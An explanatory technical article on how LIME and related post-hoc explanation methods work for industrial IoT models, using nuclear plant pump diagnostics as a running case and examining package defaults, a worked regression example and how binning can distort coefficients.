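# LIME and other model-agnostic explanation methods in industrial IoT systems: how they work, how to test them, and how far to trust them

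## Why industrial models need explaining, and what an explanation is

The industrial internet of things (IIoT) consists of networked sensors, controllers and machines in plants and infrastructure. Machine-learning models turn the data from these devices into alarms, diagnoses and forecasts. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to trace how a given reading led to a given alarm, so researchers have built methods that explain single predictions after the fact. One of the most widely used is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME estimates which parts of an input pushed a model towards its output, without access to the model's internals.

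When a model flags a pump as about to fail, the operator can either stop the line and have someone open the pump, which loses production even if nothing is wrong, or keep running and risk a breakdown. The alarm alone gives little help with that choice. An explanation might show that a high bearing temperature accounts for most of the alarm, so a maintenance engineer can check the bearing.

A well-documented case of roughly this kind comes from the Salem nuclear power plant, where motor-driven pumps send water from the Delaware River through the condenser that cools the plant's steam. Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory built diagnostic models for these pumps. According to Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, losing pumps lowers the plant's output, and losing more than half of them forces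 a shutdown. The most common problem is waterbox fouling, in which grass and debris from the river block the condenser tubes and restrict the flow. A rarer one is a fault in the diffuser, the fixed part of a pump that slows the water and turns its speed into pressure. A missed fault can lead to unplanned downtime and lost revenue, while a false alarm sends a crew to a healthy pump.

### The data and the tasks

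Each sensor on a pump produces a channel, which is one measured quantity sampled over time. The Salem channels include motor current, the temperatures of the motor's windings and its inboard and outboard bearings, and the differential temperature, which is roughly how much the cooling water warms as it passes through. The plant logs them once a minute, and Walker and colleagues reduced the data for 2009 to 2020 to one reading an hour. They had to leave out vibration because the vibration sensors were too new to have much history. That left 220,702 records for studying fouling, about a fifth labeled as fouling and the rest as healthy. The diffuser fault had 502 records.

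In network data, a flow record summarises one exchange between two devices, giving the addresses, the number of packets and bytes, and the duration. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, covers several industrial collections of such data, including one from a simulated bottle-filling factory, and warns that some collections also contain attacks that are not specific to industrial systems. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection, lists about a million samples, 41 features and four types of attack for the WUSTL-IIoT dataset, and 2.2 million samples, 61 features and 14 types of attack for Edge-IIoTset.

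Intrusion detection sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. Fault diagnosis sorts sensor readings into "healthy" and a set of named faults. Prediction of remaining useful life estimates how long a component will last once a fault has begun, so that the plant can schedule the repair. Strictly, "about to fail" is a prediction of this last type, whereas the Salem models discussed below diagnose the pump's present state. In all these tasks, the data that a deployed model receives usually change over time, because seasons change and crews replace parts. This is called drift.

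### Kinds of explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or pictures that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. The explained model is the trained model that made the prediction. The parts can be interpretable features, which are units a person can read, such as "vibration in its top quarter", even when the model itself uses raw numbers or other data that is much harder to read.

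Some models, such as a short decision tree, need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, calls this built-in interpretability "ante-hoc". Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, without changing it. A post-hoc method is model-specific if it relies on the internals of one type of model. For instance, *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) derives its explanations of compressor faults on metro trains from the paths that a reading takes through the model's decision trees. A model-agnostic method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that a user can query.

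Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Global methods have particular problems with plant data. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes as one feature changes, treat the features as partly independent. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, notes that this is rarely true of multivariate sensor data. For example, a pump's motor current and winding temperature tend to rise together, so a plot that varies one while holding the other fixed may describe conditions that never occur.

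Four post-hoc methods come up again and again in industrial work:

- LIME queries the explained model on altered copies of one input (perturbed samples) and fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the explained one, to the answers.
- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the features by means of Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff.
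- Anchors, by the same authors as LIME, searches for an if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features do.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with the motor current 5% lower, the model would have classed this pump as healthy".

Judging the results requires a few more terms. Stability is how closely explanations agree when the method is rerun or the input changes slightly. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model being explained computes. Coverage is the share of inputs to which one explanation applies. LIME's kernel width setting determines how fast a perturbed sample loses weight as it differs more from the input.

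Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that using only models people can read reduces accuracy and flexibility and ties a team to one type of explanation. With a model-agnostic method, the team can replace the model and keep the display its engineers already know, or compare several models side by side. In *TRUST XAI*, Zolanvari, Yang and colleagues (2022) make the accuracy argument for IIoT security.

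The accuracy argument looks weaker for equipment like the Salem pumps. Walker and colleagues cite work suggesting that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones on well-structured data with meaningful features, and their own fouling dataset has only seven features per record. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a readable model may be preferable when it is equally accurate or when someone needs an exact explanation. So a plant with a small table of sensor readings should probably try a readable model first. The case for a model-agnostic method is stronger when the readable model is less accurate, or when a vendor supplies a model that the plant can query but not inspect.

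### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, for example by stopping a pump because of an alarm. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. Operators mostly have to decide whether to trust a prediction, while whoever approves the model for the plant has to decide whether to trust the model. An explanation of a single alarm directly informs the operator's decision. To help people judge the model, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing them a selection of explained predictions that represent its behaviour more broadly.

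Their best illustration of the second kind is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scored 94% on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy score could not reveal the problem.

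Sensor data have such quirks too. Walker and colleagues point out that a random split of the pump records hardly measures how well a model performs on unfamiliar data, so they also trained on some pairs of pumps and tested on the others. They gave their models the week of the year as an input to capture seasonal effects. This is sensible for a river that carries debris, but a model that relied heavily on the week would go wrong in the first year that the debris came early. Explanations of a few dozen alarms could reveal that reliance beforehand.

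*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it guides. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People who trust a system too little may not use it at all, which is called disuse. Operators in paper mills, for example, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. For an industrial model, calibrated trust means relying on it more or less according to how often it is right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more trust is not good in itself, although many evaluations of explanations have measured whether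 trust increases.

An operator's trust can also match a model's trustworthiness for a bad reason. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presents trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who follows a good model because its charts look professional has the right level of trust by luck, and would also follow a bad model with the same charts.

One level of trust per system is also not enough. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a system and particular moments. Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe an example from the Salem pumps in *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*. They trained an anomaly detector only on healthy data so that it would flag anything unusual. It detected fouling with moderate success but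 missed every diffuser fault. The absence of an alarm from that detector is therefore some evidence against fouling but no evidence about the diffuser.

### Three questions about one alarm

An explanation of a model's output raises three separate questions: whether the model is right, whether the explanation matches the model, and whether the top-ranked feature is the physical cause of the trouble. People easily confuse these questions because a chart with "bearing temperature" at the top seems to answer all three. If the model is wrong, that is model error; if the explanation doesn't match the model, that is explanation error. Even when neither error is present, the top-ranked feature may not be the physical cause.

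In the same 2024 report, Walker and colleagues ran three models on the pump data: a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a neural network, and support vector regression, which fits a smooth function to the data. They combined the models' diagnoses by vote and used LIME to rank each model's features. In two of the four test cases, the models disagreed.

| Actual condition | Model | Diagnosis | Top feature according to LIME |
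|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser fault | Random forest | Right | Inboard bearing temperature |
| Diffuser fault | Neural network | Right | Differential temperature, as evidence against a diffuser fault |
| Diffuser fault | Support vector regression | Wrong (fouling) | Differential temperature |
| Waterbox fouling | Random forest | Wrong | Differential temperature |
| Waterbox fouling | Neural network | Right | Differential temperature |
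| Waterbox fouling | Support vector regression | Wrong | Differential temperature |

Take the fouling case first. A rise in differential temperature is a recognised symptom of fouling, so an engineer who compared the top features with plant knowledge would probably have approved all three models. Two of them were wrong, and so was the majority vote. A sensible-looking top feature is therefore poor evidence that a diagnosis is correct, and agreement between explanations doesn't rescue it. Only the condition of the pump answers the first question, or, before anyone has opened the pump, the model's record on similar cases. Here even the record may have been a weak guide. A separate check classed none of the test readings as lying within the range of the training data, which would mean that the models were extrapolating, however confident their outputs. (The check itself may have been too strict.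 Walker and colleagues suspect the number of variables or the imbalance in the training data.)

The diffuser case raises the second question. The random forest and the neural network both diagnosed the fault correctly, but their explanations ranked different features highest. That alone doesn't prove either explanation wrong, since two models can reach the same answer by different routes. In the forest's explanation, an inboard bearing temperature between 90.56 and 107.91 °F counted heavily towards a diffuser fault. When the researchers plotted the historical records, the diffuser readings fell between the clusters for healthy and fouled pumps, so a forest could plausibly have learned such a band. But the plot shows only the data, not whether the forest relies on that band. A more direct check would be to move the bearing temperature out of the band, hold the other channels fixed, and measure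 how far the forest's confidence in the diagnosis falls. If it barely fell, the explanation would be suspect even though the diagnosis was right. LIME can fail in this way because its surrogate is usually linear, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is strongly nonlinear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation.

Even if the forest is right and the explanation is faithful, LIME has almost certainly not found the cause of the fault. A bearing temperature in the nineties does not damage a diffuser. Records of past diffuser faults happen to fall in that temperature band, and a hot summer or a new bearing could plausibly put a healthy pump there too. A reliable symptom may be all the operator needs to decide whether to stop the pump, but it is not enough to choose the repair, because replacing the bearing will not fix the diffuser.

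Published work blurs this distinction. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* presents the features that exceed the thresholds along a tree's path as the "causal pattern" of the failure. For an oil leak in the compressor, these include a high flowmeter reading. Reading the path directly from the tree leaves less room for explanation error than fitting a surrogate does. But the thresholds only mark where the tree separates past records, and the leak could just as well cause the high flow reading as result from it.

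*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a study of vibration monitoring in a dairy plant, is more careful, and its case is more extreme. Its models learned to predict a label set by a threshold on overall vibration strength, which was also one of their inputs. It was therefore almost inevitable that they would classify every record correctly, as they did, and the explanations correctly traced the decision to that input. Vibration along one axis also ranked high, which the paper attributes to how the sensor was mounted. The explanations fitted the models, but the ranking reflected the labelling rule and the sensor's mounting, and gave no evidence of what was wearing out in the machine.

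## How LIME computes an explanation, step by step

The top features in the pump table came from surrogate models, whose coefficients LIME presents as its explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues described the general method mainly with text and image examples. Ribeiro also wrote the open-source lime package, whose code determines the details for tables of numbers. Plant data often come as tables, so the package's defaults matter as much as the paper, and the two differ in several places.

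### The objective

LIME defines the explanation of an input as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

"Argmin" means the g that makes the bracket smallest. The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the input, for example one hour's readings from a pump, and ξ(x) is the explanation of the model's output for x.
- f is the explained model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class.
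- G is a family of surrogate models simple enough to read, such as linear models or short decision trees, and g is one member of that family.
- πₓ(z) is the weight of a perturbed sample z. It falls as z becomes less like x.
- L(f, g, πₓ) measures how badly g imitates f on the perturbed samples, with more emphasis on those that have a high weight.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features with a nonzero coefficient.

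The two terms trade off against each other. A linear surrogate that uses all 61 features of the Edge-IIoTset network data can imitate the model at least as well as one that uses five, but few operators could read it during an alarm.

For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues measure the misfit by weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

LIME represents each sample in two forms. The explained model takes z, the complete set of raw numbers, while the surrogate takes only z′, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per interpretable feature. A 1 means the sample still matches the input on that feature, and a 0 means LIME has changed it. The input is therefore a row of ones. Each surrogate coefficient measures how much the surrogate's output differs between keeping a feature and changing it, whatever units the sensor uses.

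### From reference data to perturbed samples

In text, changing a feature is easy, because LIME can delete a word. A pump record has no equivalent. The model needs some number for the bearing temperature, so the package has to find a replacement value. It takes one from reference data, a table with the same columns as the model's input. (The package calls this table the training data, but it need not be the data that trained the model. A plant that bought its model from a vendor could use its own logs.)

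According to the LIME package's source code, LIME by default cuts each numeric feature at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the reference data. Each of the four resulting bins holds about a quarter of the readings, and the bin that contains the input's value becomes the interpretable feature. The package labels a middle bin with its lower and upper edges, to two decimal places. The bearing-temperature band in the Salem forest's explanation has this form. If it was a LIME bin, its edges came from the reference data, and the forest may not have a threshold near either of them.

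To build a perturbed sample, LIME draws a value for each feature separately. It first draws a bin, then draws a number from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The distribution has the mean and standard deviation of the reference readings in that bin.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a mathematical analysis of this default procedure, treats the four bins as equally likely, but the package's *lime tabular* module draws each bin in proportion to its share of the reference data. The two approaches are equivalent unless many readings are tied. For example, if a valve is fully closed, at a reading of 0, in 60% of the records, its 25th and 50th percentiles are both 0. The package merges those two cuts, leaving three bins that hold 60%, 15% and 25% of the data. Categorical features, such as the protocol in a flow record, are not binned. LIME draws each of their values as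 often as it occurs in the reference data.

LIME then codes each feature as 1 if its drawn bin matches the input's bin and 0 if it doesn't. With quartile bins, a feature matches about one time in four, so a typical perturbed sample of the seven-feature Salem data changes five features. All seven match about once in 16,000 draws, so most runs of 5,000 samples contain no complete match apart from the input itself.

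A feature marked as kept has usually still changed a little, because LIME redraws its value within the same bin. Knab and colleagues describe the 1 that marks such a feature as meaning "retained", which is true of a word in a text but only roughly true of a sensor reading. If a bearing's temperature is at a record high, most of the samples that "keep" it contain ordinary readings from the top quarter.

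Drawing the features independently also produces combinations that no pump would show. For example, about one sample in sixteen will pair a top-quarter motor current with a bottom-quarter winding temperature. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness. The lime repository lists conditional sampling, which would preserve the links between features, as future work. The R package iml uses the original data as its samples instead of drawing new values from normal distributions.

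The package then sends all the samples to the model and records the outputs. By default there are 5,000 samples, and the first row is the unaltered input.

### Weighting the samples

Each sample gets a weight that depends on how many features left their bins:

weight = exp(−c / 2ν²)

Here c is the number of changed features and ν is the kernel width. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default width is 0.75·√d, where d is the number of columns. For the seven Salem features, ν is about 1.98. The unaltered input has a weight of 1, a sample with one changed feature has 0.88, one with five changed features has 0.53, and one with all seven changed has 0.41. The default weighting is therefore only loosely local, since even the least similar sample counts for about two-fifths as much as the input.

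Published formulas for this step differ from the code, which can cause errors when reproducing a result. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default width as √(0.75d), but the code uses 0.75√d. The published width would raise the lowest weight in the pump example from 0.41 to 0.51. Ribeiro and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance. The package takes the square root of that expression, which gives exp(−D²/(2σ²)). Anyone copying a width from a paper that uses their formula therefore has to divide it by √2 before using it in the package.

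### Fitting the surrogate and choosing its features

The package fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with an added penalty on the squares of the coefficients. In symbols, it minimises

Σ weight · (f(z) − g(z′))² + λ · Σ (coefficient)²

with λ = 1 by default, and it leaves the intercept out of the penalty. With thousands of samples, the penalty shrinks the coefficients only slightly. The package then sorts the coefficients by absolute size and shows the largest, up to ten by default. It also returns the intercept, the surrogate's own prediction for the input, and a weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

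When there are more features than the user wants to see, LIME keeps only some of them. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K features by setting Ω to zero for a surrogate with at most K nonzero coefficients and to infinity for any other. Finding the best K features by trying every subset would take far too long. For example, there are about 90 billion ways to choose 10 of the 61 Edge-IIoTset features.

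LIME's shortcut for choosing features is called K-Lasso. Lasso is a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, and unlike the ridge penalty, it can push a coefficient to exactly zero. A strong enough penalty removes every feature, and features enter the model as the penalty weakens. K-Lasso follows this path to find K features. Because Lasso also shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps, K-Lasso then discards those coefficients and fits an unpenalized weighted least-squares regression to the chosen features.

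The package offers Lasso but doesn't use it by default. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it applies forward selection, starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that raises the weighted R² most. For more than six, it fits a lightly penalised ridge regression to all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients. In either case, it then fits the ridge regression described above. An industrial paper that cites the 2016 algorithm but uses the package's default settings therefore probably doesn't use Lasso. Feature selection hardly matters for the Salem data, because the default limit of ten exceeds the seven available features.

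### Explaining a class

LIME fits each surrogate to a single number, which for a classifier is the probability of one class. It fits a separate surrogate for each class the user wants explained. All the surrogates use the same perturbed samples, so explaining another class requires no further queries to the model.

In a two-class problem, the explanations for the two classes have the same coefficients with opposite signs, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A feature with a coefficient of +0.53 for "fault" has −0.53 for "healthy". An operator sees a negative coefficient as evidence against a diagnosis, as with the differential temperature in the neural network's explanation of the diffuser fault.

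By default, the LIME package explains class 1, counting from 0, regardless of which class the model predicted. This works for a detector with 0 for "healthy" and 1 for "fault", but it can mislead with other classifiers. If the classes are "diffuser fault", "fouling" and "healthy", in that order, the package explains fouling even when the model diagnoses a diffuser fault. The user can request an explanation of the most probable class instead.

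Some industrial systems return only a label, such as "alarm". The general method allows f to be a plain 0 or 1, but the package stops with an error if a classifier supplies no probabilities. An engineer can write a small function that turns each label into the probabilities 0 and 1, but the result is coarser. If every perturbed sample gets the same label, all the coefficients are zero.

For a regression model, such as one that predicts remaining useful life, the surrogate approximates the predicted value itself rather than a class probability. Its coefficients are in the same units as the prediction, such as hours.

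### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model gives a pump a fault probability of 0.90. The explanation has two interpretable features, vibration and temperature, and each is either kept in its original bin (1) or changed (0). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one sample for each combination, halves a sample's weight for each changed feature, and has no ridge penalty.

| Vibration | Temperature | Fault probability | Weight |
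|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The surrogate is g = b₀ + b₁ · vibration + b₂ · temperature. The best coefficients minimise

1·(0.90 − b₀ − b₁ − b₂)² + 0.5·(0.60 − b₀ − b₁)² + 0.5·(0.30 − b₀ − b₂)² + 0.25·(0.20 − b₀)²

Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives three equations:

- 2.25b₀ + 1.5b₁ + 1.5b₂ = 1.40
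- 1.5b₀ + 1.5b₁ + b₂ = 1.20
- 1.5b₀ + b₁ + 1.5b₂ = 1.05

Multiplying the top equation by two-thirds gives 1.5b₀ + b₁ + b₂ = 0.933. Subtracting this from the middle equation leaves 0.5b₁ = 0.267, so the vibration coefficient is 0.533. Subtracting it from the bottom equation leaves 0.5b₂ = 0.117, so the temperature coefficient is 0.233. Substituting both coefficients into the top equation gives an intercept of 0.111.

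For the four rows of the table, this surrogate returns 0.878, 0.644, 0.344 and 0.111. Its weighted squared errors add up to 0.00444. The weighted squared differences between the model's outputs and their weighted mean of 0.622 add up to 0.1739. The weighted R² is therefore 1 − 0.00444/0.1739 = 0.974.

Each coefficient equals the difference between two weighted averages of the fault probability, which is a quicker way to compute it. With vibration kept, the weighted average is (1 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60)/1.5 = 0.800. With vibration changed, it is (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20)/0.75 = 0.267. The vibration coefficient is the difference, 0.533. This shortcut works because the ones and zeros for the two features are uncorrelated once the weights are applied. That is also very nearly true with the default settings and many samples, because LIME draws the features independently and each changed feature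 multiplies the weight by the same factor. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to values that depend only on the settings and on averages of the model's output.

The vibration coefficient means that the model's fault probability is on average 0.53 higher when vibration stays in its bin than when it leaves, with more weight on samples that resemble the input. It does not mean that each extra unit of vibration adds 0.53, or that vibration accounts for 53% of the alarm. It also isn't the exact effect of changing vibration alone. In the table, that change lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. If the temperature has already changed, the drop is only 0.40. The coefficient is a weighted average of these two drops, and a linear surrogate cannot show that they differ. The coefficients also describe the model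 rather than the condition of the pump.

The approximation can still be good enough to predict the model's output. A blog post in the lime repository explains a newsgroup message to which a random forest gave a probability of 0.57 for atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to 0.31. The post reports that the actual probability came close to that.

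In practice, LIME does not draw the combinations equally often. With quartile bins, vibration and temperature both stay in their original bins in only 1/16 of the samples. Each of the two mixed combinations makes up 3/16, and both features change in the remaining 9/16. With these proportions and the same outputs and weights as in the table, the vibration coefficient falls to 0.48, the temperature coefficient falls to 0.18 and the intercept rises to 0.168, even though the model being explained is the same. The coefficients fall because samples in which both features change now have more influence on the averages, and in this model each feature matters less when the other has already changed.

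A real run also adds the ridge penalty. With four samples, the penalty would shrink the vibration coefficient to 0.178, a third of its unpenalized value, but with 5,000 samples it shrinks the coefficient by about 0.2%.

### Running time

When the model being explained is slow, LIME spends nearly all its time querying it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the running time depends on the speed of the model and the number of samples, not on the size of the dataset. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds with 5,000 samples. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. Knab and colleagues still list computing time among LIME's known problems.

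A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for a pump that the plant logs once a minute. On a network monitor that handles thousands of flows a second, LIME could explain only the alarms, and perhaps not all of them. Access to the model can matter more than its speed. The package sends its 5,000 samples for a table in one batch, but a vendor's system that accepts one query at a time and takes 20 milliseconds to answer would need 100 seconds for a single explanation. Explaining a whole model takes many more queries. SP-LIME, the procedure that selects representative explanations, computes 1,000 explanations to choose from by default in the package, which requires five million queries.

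### What the user has to choose

The default procedure hides at least six decisions.

| Choice | Default in the lime package | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | None; the user must supply a table | Any records with the model's input columns |
| Bins | Quartiles | Deciles, bins based on class labels, custom bins, or no bins |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | Any number |
| Kernel width | 0.75·√d | Any width, or a different weighting function |
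| Features shown | At most 10 | Any number, with a choice of selection methods |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression with λ = 1 | Other regressions that have coefficients and accept sample weights |

LIME has no default reference data, and it is easy to choose a reference table without noticing that you have made a choice. The table sets the bin edges and the replacement values, so it determines what the input is compared with. A year of logs from healthy pumps makes that baseline normal operation, while a table that includes fouled pumps makes it a mixture of healthy and fouled operation. Rare faults have almost no influence in either case. For example, adding the Salem diffuser records to the much larger fouling data would barely change the quartiles.

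For label-based bins, a small decision tree splits each feature where the classes differ most, into at most eight bins. This could suit fault data better than quartiles, but it requires labels. If the user turns binning off, LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution around its average in the reference data, and the coefficients refer to standardised sensor values instead of bins. Another setting centres the draws on the input, which seems better suited to a local method. This setting has no effect when binning is on, and the package doesn't warn the user.

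In theory, the set of surrogate models G can include decision trees, but the package needs a surrogate with coefficients because it builds the explanation from them. For windows of sensor data, the package has a variant that turns each channel at each time step into a separate column.

Other software built around lime changes some of these defaults. The Python library xailib uses 1,000 samples instead of 5,000. DIANNA's *lime_tabular* sets the kernel width to 25 regardless of the number of columns. With seven binned features and the usual weight formula, a sample that differed from the original in all seven would then have a weight of 0.994, so the weighting would have almost no effect. Two studies that both report "LIME with default settings" may therefore have computed quite different things, and readers can tell only if the studies name the software, its version and the settings.

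## What the coefficients mean, and how the settings change them

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, by Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg, gives an explicit formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. We can use it to see what a coefficient measures and to calculate how changing the bins or the kernel width affects it.

Suppose each feature has p bins and the kernel width is so large that all perturbed samples have practically the same weight. The coefficient of a feature is then

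p/(p − 1) × (average output when the feature stays in its bin − overall average output)

Both averages are over the perturbed samples. The overall average includes the one sample in p that keeps the feature in its bin, and the factor p/(p − 1) corrects for this overlap. The result is the average output when the feature stays in its bin minus the average output when it leaves, as in the worked example. At smaller kernel widths, these averages are weighted.

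For example, a pump model with four bins per feature might give an average fault probability of 0.30 over all samples and 0.45 over samples with the bearing temperature in its top quarter. The coefficient for "bearing temperature in its top quarter" is then 4/3 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.20. The average over the other three quarters must be 0.25, so the coefficient equals the difference between the averages inside and outside the top quarter.

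### Why the average is not very local

In the large-width formula, a feature's coefficient depends on the input only through that feature's bin. Two pumps with bearing temperatures in the same bin get the same bearing-temperature coefficient, however much their other readings differ. Although the L in LIME stands for "local", such a coefficient is close to a coarse reading of a partial dependence plot, which is a global method.

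The default kernel width barely changes this. In data with seven columns, the weights lower the average number of changed columns only from 5.25 to 5.08. The weights matter even less when there are more columns. With 61 numeric columns, a typical sample changes about 46, plus or minus three or four, and the weights of such samples vary by only about 5% in either direction. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which proposes a variant called HF-LIME, concludes that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local".

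Whether that matters depends on how strongly the features interact. Imagine a model with seven columns that uses only two of them: the fault probability is 1 if vibration and temperature are both in their top quarters, and 0 otherwise. One pump vibrates strongly and runs hot. Another vibrates just as strongly, but its temperature is in the bottom quarter. With the default settings and many samples, the formula gives these values:

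| | Hot pump | Cold pump |
|---|---|---|
| Model's fault probability | 1 | 0 |
| LIME coefficient for vibration | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| LIME coefficient for temperature | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Surrogate's output at the input | 0.47 | 0.18 |

LIME gives vibration nearly the same coefficient for both pumps. This is misleading for the cold pump, because changing its vibration alone would never change the model's output. The coefficient is positive because LIME also averages over samples with different temperatures, some of which describe hot pumps.

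*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows the same artifact on a regression tree fitted to a function with a single bump. The tree's output is flat far from the bump, but a feature can still get a large coefficient there if the input falls in the same bin as the bump along that feature. The artifact should be less visible in data with many columns, where such alignments are less common.

The surrogate's output can also differ from the model's even at the input being explained, as the last row of the table shows. All inputs in the same set of bins get the same surrogate, so it cannot match a model whose output varies among them. For the hot pump, the gap is large even though the model's output doesn't vary within the bins, because a linear surrogate cannot represent "both at once".

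Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, measured this gap in 160 explanation tasks drawn from 16 datasets. LIME's surrogate, which had five features, missed the model's output in all 160. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. (Half the tasks used classifiers that returned only −1 or +1, which is hard for a linear surrogate to match. Gaps for models that return probabilities are probably smaller.)

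### What the theory guarantees

For a linear model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature, and the kernel width has no effect. More generally, if a model's output is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each LIME coefficient depends only on its own feature's effect. The explanation of a sum of models is also the sum of their explanations. Because a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

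A feature that the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, whatever form the model takes. So if the destination port consistently gets a large coefficient when LIME explains an intrusion detector's alarm, the detector uses the port somewhere. But it may not use the port for alarms like that one, as the cold pump shows.

Small changes to the model also cause only limited changes in the explanation. For seven columns, four bins and the default width, the bound in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* is roughly 11 times the largest change in output. If retraining changes no output by more than 0.01, the coefficient vector moves by at most about 0.11.

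### How the bins can erase or reverse a coefficient

Even when LIME's coefficient is proportional to the model's, it can be zero or have the opposite sign, because the factor of proportionality can be zero or negative. One example is a model with a single feature, f(x) = λx, and reference data spread evenly between −10 and 10.

With four bins, the edges are at −5, 0 and 5, and the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, where the average output is 2.5λ. The average output over the other three bins is (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 × λ = −0.83λ. The coefficient is the difference between these two averages, 3.33λ.

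With five bins, the edges lie at −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the same input falls in the middle bin. The average output is 0 both in that bin and over the other four, so the coefficient is 0 however large λ is. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports this effect in practice for a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

| Input | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | LIME, binning off | Kernel SHAP |
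|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3.33λ | 0 | 5.77λ | −0.1λ |
| 0.1 | 3.33λ | 0 | 5.77λ | 0.1λ |
| 1 | 3.33λ | 0 | 5.77λ | λ |
| 4.9 | 3.33λ | 5λ | 5.77λ | 4.9λ |
| 5.1 | 10λ | 5λ | 5.77λ | 5.1λ |
| 9 | 10λ | 10λ | 5.77λ | 9λ |

A model may therefore use a feature even when its coefficient is zero, because the model's average output in this bin may simply equal its average elsewhere. An operator who sees a near-zero coefficient for an ordinary temperature cannot tell whether the model ignores temperature or uses it but has a similar average output at other temperatures.

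The top two rows matter most for a noisy sensor. When the reading drops from 0.1 to −0.1, the model's output changes by 0.2λ, which is 1% of its range, but the four-bin coefficient flips from 3.33λ to −3.33λ. If the true value is 0.1 and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of the readings will fall below zero. Consecutive explanations of a steady machine would then show the same sensor as evidence for a fault one minute and against it the next. Drawing more perturbed samples won't help, because the flip isn't caused by randomness between runs.

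This is not a rare accident of the example. With quartile bins, one edge is always the median of the reference data, and a machine in normal operation will often produce readings near its own median. An odd number of bins removes that edge but gives the same ordinary readings a coefficient near zero. Where engineers already use alarm limits, custom bins with edges at those limits seem preferable to either, because a change in the explanation at an edge would then coincide with a change that the plant considers meaningful. (Readings that hover around a limit would still cause flips.)

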